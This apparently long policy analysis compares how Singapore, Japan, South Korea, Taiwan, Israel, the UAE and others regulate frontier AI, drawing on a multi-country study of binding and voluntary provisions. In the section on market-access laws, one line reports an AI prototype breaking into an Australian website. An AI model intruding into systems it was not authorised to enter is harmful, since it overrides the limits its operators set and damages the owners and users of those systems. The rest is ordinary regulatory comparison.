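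Singapore might do better with partners. In September it joined more than 20 countries in backing a call from the leaders of Finland and Norway to control frontier models. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan argued the same month that countries with different laws could still agree on evaluations, safeguards and incident reporting. Developers could follow a single deadline and a shared list of contacts more easily than 20 separate rules, and a company that ignored them would offend 20 markets at once. The countries have not yet agreed on a deadline.

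### Trust without access

There is a good case for Singapore's voluntary approach to frontier models. Companies tell a regulator what the law requires, after their lawyers have reviewed it, but they may speak more freely to a host that can't fine them. Singapore has twice used this position to get competitors from the United States and China to contribute to a single research agenda, and within weeks of the Australian disclosure it brought American and Chinese officials together with the companies involved. Its institute also offers developers skill in testing models in Asian languages, which they may lack. None of this needed a law, and one aimed at the companies might have kept some participants away.

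There are doubts about what Singapore gains from its voluntary approach. The approach has brought conversations, contributors and an agreement with Anthropic, but Singapore couldn't examine Mythos when MPs wanted to know how dangerous it was, and it still has no priority access to unreleased models. It relies on companies' cooperation for notification. Its institute has no power to act on its findings, so it depends on developers to give it access and to respond to what it finds. No developer appears to have changed or delayed a model because of a test done in Singapore.

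Singapore would not necessarily have done better with more legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel developers to hand over models either, yet it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. The institute's larger technical staff, its close work with the American government, or Britain's size may explain the difference. Singapore could hire more testers, but it can't do much about the last two.

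A law that set conditions for selling a model in the country, as such laws usually do, would also have missed both of the year's most serious cases. Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos in Singapore, and the model that broke into the Australian website was a prototype that OpenAI wasn't selling anywhere. A frontier model can be dangerous before it goes on sale, when a small state's threat to close its market to the model has no effect. Singapore would need to put duties on the company itself and back them with a threat to bar its other products.

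The government could also use its purchasing power, which requires neither legislation nor developers' goodwill. It could refuse to renew contracts for AI tools unless the supplier agreed to report, within a day, any incident in which one of its agents had entered a Singaporean system. Anthropic would have some reason to agree, since more than 1,500 officers use Claude Code in one agency alone. Ordinary courts could enforce the clause, but it would cover only developers that sell to the government.

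## Does being small explain the choice?

Singapore has little leverage over frontier developers because its market is small and none of them is based there. Many larger countries also have no frontier developer, but some have markets that developers would not want to lose. If a small market were the main reason to prefer voluntary guidance, we would expect those countries to have written more binding rules.

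### Nineteen countries and the EU

The working paper that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026 is the best available test. Five researchers covered nineteen countries (counting Taiwan), from France and Japan to Peru and Kenya, plus the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July they searched laws, strategies and official guidance, and didn't accept summaries or news reports as sources. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas:

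- assessing risks serious enough to disrupt a whole sector or society
- testing models, or checking claims about them
- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

When a complete search of a country's documents turned up nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding.

The 101 documents contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. The count is fifteen in the paper's conclusion, and its country table gives sixteen only if EU law counts for Germany. Chile is among the sixteen because of a bill that hasn't passed. So most governments have written about the same problems, but few of them require anyone to act.

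For example, the researchers found 136 provisions on testing, of which 90 let organisations assess themselves and six are binding. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model. One passage contradicts this by counting Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. But the Korea Legislation Research Institute translates that article's title as "Support for verification and certification", which sounds more like help than a duty, so the abstract is probably right.

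In the countries studied outside the EU, no developer had a binding duty to report serious incidents. If Singapore had required AI companies to report breaches, as MPs suggested in October, it would have been ahead of Japan, Britain and Canada. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also looks less unusual because, of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds, the AI Office.

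### Three small states in the figures

The following table compares the three small states in the study with four larger economies. The shares of the world economy are rough estimates and don't come from the study.

| | Share of world economy | Provisions found | Binding provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3.7% | 25 | 0 |
| India | 3.5% | 20 | 1 |
| UK | 3.4% | 44 | 12 |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 16 | 8 |
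| UAE | 0.5% | 32 | 2 |
| Singapore | 0.5% | 27 | Some, in 3 of its 13 documents |
| Israel | 0.5% | 8 | 0 |

Singapore has provisions in all four areas, though only one on systemic risk. Its only firm commitment on testing is a promise in the 2023 national AI strategy that the government itself will test frontier models. That promise is hard to keep when a developer won't hand over the model, as the government found with Mythos.

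Israel has the fewest provisions of the three, but one of its documents is useful despite being short. In September 2025 its anti-money-laundering authority told banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake gives them grounds for suspicion. This is only guidance, but the law already required banks to report suspicious activity, and the authority already had staff to read the reports. Singapore's generative AI framework, by contrast, only proposes a reporting system.

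The UAE has twice as many provisions as South Korea, but only two are binding, a quarter of South Korea's number. Both come from Regulation 10 in Dubai's financial zone. The UAE also has most of the sample's bans aimed at loss of control, meaning systems that people can't correct or shut down. One set of Emirati ethics principles rules out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, but sets no penalty. A guidance note the central bank issued in February 2026 has more force. It calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year, and an expert told the researchers that it works like law because a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

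### What the counts can't show

The figures are good enough for a broad comparison, but small differences between countries don't mean much. AI models helped extract 471 of the 587 records, which include the absences, and a researcher then checked each one against the original text. Nobody on the team read Hebrew or Arabic well, so the results for Israel and the UAE depend partly on machine translation and outside experts.

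The researchers also excluded defence and national security, where Israel in particular may have rules it doesn't publish. They left out companies' own pledges, such as G42's safety framework, and laws that affect AI without addressing general-purpose models. Much of the binding law that Singaporean firms face is of this last kind, including the Cybersecurity Act. The EU does best partly because the researchers took some of their categories from the EU AI Act.

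The data end on 30 July 2026, before MAS issued its guidelines for banks and the UAE's law on government AI. They cover what documents require, not whether anyone complies.

Estonia has no entry of its own. France and Germany are the closest comparison, since EU law binds them too. Together they have fifteen national provisions, none binding. Estonia looks much like these larger countries, with plans and free software at home and binding rules from the EU.

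### Larger economies that chose guidance

Suppose the invented developer from the first section, with $20 billion in yearly sales, sells to each country in proportion to the size of its economy. It would make about $220 million a year in profit in Japan and $210 million in India. Either country could insist on the $40 million redesign that a state with 0.5% of sales couldn't get, but neither has required anything of the kind. India's real share of paid AI sales may be lower than its share of the world economy, but it would have to be less than a fifth as large to change the result.

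Japan has a general AI statute, the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, explain that the act lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, but not fine companies. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms read a ministry's guidance as meaning "obey". The government also uses its purchasing power through a 2026 guideline for buying generative AI, which requires suppliers to complete check sheets, with verification before release and again after a major update to the model. Guidance can therefore be a sensible choice for a large country whose firms expect to follow it.

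India's reasons seem different. Its 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents that would carry no threat of penalties, and a central bank committee recommended tolerance towards banks that report problems in good faith. Both assume that firms will disclose more if disclosure is safe, which is also an argument for Singapore's confidential testing sandbox. India does have some binding rules. Under rules from February 2026, online platforms that fail to act on certain illegal AI-generated content can lose their protection from liability for what users post.

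Britain's twelve binding provisions come from two laws, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none binds the developer of a general-purpose model. So even countries with enough customers to have bargaining power do not bind these developers. The analyst Anton Leicht, whom the researchers cite, argues that enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile even for the EU. If so, fear of a quarrel with Washington may matter as much as a country's share of a developer's sales, and Japan, Britain and Singapore all have that fear.

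Size also doesn't explain the choice because a small economy can still adopt binding rules. Vietnam, whose economy is slightly smaller than Singapore's, passed a binding AI law in December 2025 that regulates the AI local hospitals and banks use.

### Does a weaker industry make governments bolder?

Schwab and colleagues suggest another pattern, in which governments become less ambitious about regulation as their AI industries grow. They point to Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, whose bills would require developers to assess risks, test models and, in some cases, report incidents. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner, and Kenya's and Nigeria's would have a regulator accredit auditors. Countries with bigger AI industries, such as Japan and Singapore, rely on voluntary methods.

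The explanation is plausible, because a country with few AI companies has few local firms to object to a strict law, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers rank countries by a score that mixes economic weight, military power, diplomacy and other factors, so it doesn't measure the AI industry well. All four countries with ambitious bills are among the nine in the lower half of the ranking, but the other five (Switzerland, Taiwan, the UAE, South Africa and Peru) have no comparable bill.

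Counting laws instead of bills reverses the pattern. In the upper half, South Korea has passed a general AI law, and France and Germany are subject to the EU's. None of the four ambitious bills had passed by 30 July 2026. The sample has only nineteen countries, so one parliamentary vote in Brazil could change the result, and the researchers acknowledge that their data are inconclusive.

Drafting a strict bill is also much easier than passing or enforcing one. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they expected their country's bill to go no further in its current form. One said that it was closely modelled on the EU's act and that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at hearings. Kenya and Nigeria also had earlier bills, both from 2023. Okolo and Raji describe a Kenyan bill that would have required licences for robotics and AI, which critics faulted for lacking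 effective enforcement. The Nigerian bill included risk assessment and penalties but didn't distinguish between high and low risks. These bills show what some lawmakers want, but a budget or a team of inspectors would be stronger evidence of a government's priorities.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both passed general AI laws, and neither is home to a frontier developer. Only the Korean law puts duties on companies.

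The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest rules for ordinary businesses cover "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the fields covered, including medical devices, energy supply, transport, school assessment, hiring and loans. A Korean company providing a loan-scoring model would have to work out beforehand whether the law treats the model as high-impact. If so, the company would need plans for managing risks, explaining decisions and protecting users, as well as human oversight and documents to prove all this.

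The law also requires labels on AI-generated content, and realistic deepfakes must have visible ones. Developers must find, assess and reduce safety risks throughout a model's life, but according to Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, this duty applies only to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights. Larger foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint a representative there, so the ministry has someone to contact.

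*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on governments' powers to halt AI systems, says the science minister can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A lender without the required plans might therefore have to switch off its loan model until it had them. But a company that ignores the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. The invented developer would make about $96 million in profit a year in Korea, so it would earn back the fine in less than two hours. The EU can fine a developer €15 million or more.

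South Korea's science ministry, MSIT, also announced in November 2025 that it wouldn't impose fines for at least the law's first year. If it has kept to that, the earliest fines will come in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that, unlike the EU's law, the Korean one bans no uses of AI outright.

Most of South Korea's duties, such as plans, labels and a local contact, cost companies little, and a small state like Singapore could impose them without driving developers away. Because the fine is low, compliance depends heavily on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry, as it does with much voluntary guidance.

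Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which the legislature passed in December 2025, places no obligations on private companies (Li and Hsiung, *AI Watch*), so they face no penalties under it. The act sets out seven principles for the government, including transparency, accountability and human autonomy, and puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge (Focus Taiwan, *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare*, 2025).

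Taiwan's act does give the government a firm task. Law.asia's *AI Basic Act* reports that the government has two years from January 2026 to review existing laws and fix any that conflict with the act or leave gaps. In July the digital ministry issued a framework that tells sector authorities to classify AI risks in fifteen fields. Israel's 2023 policy only advised similar work, whereas Taiwan has put the request into a statute. The government may still miss the deadline, but legislators can then point to a broken legal duty.

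### Specifying a practice and requiring it

Neither Taiwan's new AI act nor the framework from Singapore's IMDA imposes duties on a shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds. A Singaporean shop can at least learn from the framework how to limit the agent's access to other people's orders. A list of countries with AI laws would still make Taiwan look stricter, because Singapore has no such law.

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a scoring method that separates these qualities. It has 25 criteria, each with questions that an evaluator scores from 1 (no provision) to 5 (full and specific). They haven't published complete scores for any country, but in their example question, on legal force, the EU and Korean acts would each get 5 and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* would get 2. They stress that this score doesn't measure the quality of the advice, which in Singapore's case may be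 clearer than a broadly worded law.

Averaging the two qualities would be misleading. A framework that scores 5 for detail and 2 for legal force has the same average, 3.5, as a vague statute that scores 2 for detail and 5 for force. But the shop could refuse to follow the framework's detailed advice, whereas under the statute it could be punished for breaking a rule it can't interpret. The framework would improve if some of its advice became compulsory, while the statute needs clearer instructions.

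Binding documents can also be less precise than non-binding ones. Schwab and colleagues found that only five of the twenty binding documents in their sample define general-purpose AI or something similar, compared with nearly half of the others.

The score for legal force doesn't measure what happens to a firm that disobeys. South Korea gets 5 out of 5 even though its largest fine is about $20,000. Japan's act is also a statute, but the worst a company can expect under it is bad publicity. A bank that ignores MAS's guidelines breaks no law, but MAS can still order it to change. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore score sanctions separately, and admit that a review of documents can underrate guidance that strongly shapes what firms do.

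### The four states side by side

Existing institutions explain the binding rules better than size does. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on that role. Of the 31 that governments created or proposed specifically for AI, only four have, or would have, enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the UAE and a Kenyan office proposed in a bill. Schwab and colleagues hypothesize that governments regulate AI through whichever bodies already have power over someone.

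This fits the four states fairly well. Singapore's banks answer to MAS, Israeli companies that handle personal data answer to the privacy authority, and firms in Dubai's financial zone answer to its data protection commissioner. All three regulators had other duties before AI. For more than a year, the government assigned no one to enforce Estonia's ban on software that reads employees' emotions. The American conditions on G42's chips also rely on an older system, export licensing, though a foreign one.

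| | Who issues guidance | Who could enforce it | What is binding | What prompted the binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | IMDA and the PDPC for firms in general, MAS for finance, CSA for security, the health ministry for hospitals | MAS, through its powers over banks. The PDPC, where personal data is involved. Nobody, for the frameworks on generative AI and agents | A ban on deepfakes of election candidates, and security duties for essential services | The risk of faked candidates before the 2025 election, and cyberattacks |
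| Israel | The Innovation Ministry for regulators, an inter-ministerial team for finance, the Privacy Protection Authority for personal data | The banking supervisor, through directives. The Privacy Protection Authority, through fines | The amended privacy law. A cyber defence bill passed its first reading in June 2026 | A long effort to update privacy law, and wartime cyberattacks |
| UAE | The federal government, Dubai, and the central bank with other financial regulators | Financial regulators, through licences. The new AI and Data Authority, if it gets clear powers | Regulation 10 in Dubai's financial zone, a law on federal bodies' own AI, and American conditions on G42's chips | The zone's wish to attract business, the plan to move half of government services to AI agents, and American worries about China |
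| Estonia | The government, and the State Information System Authority for security | The European Commission, for general-purpose models. A national authority, which Estonia had yet to appoint in June 2026 | The EU AI Act, in stages since February 2025 | EU membership |
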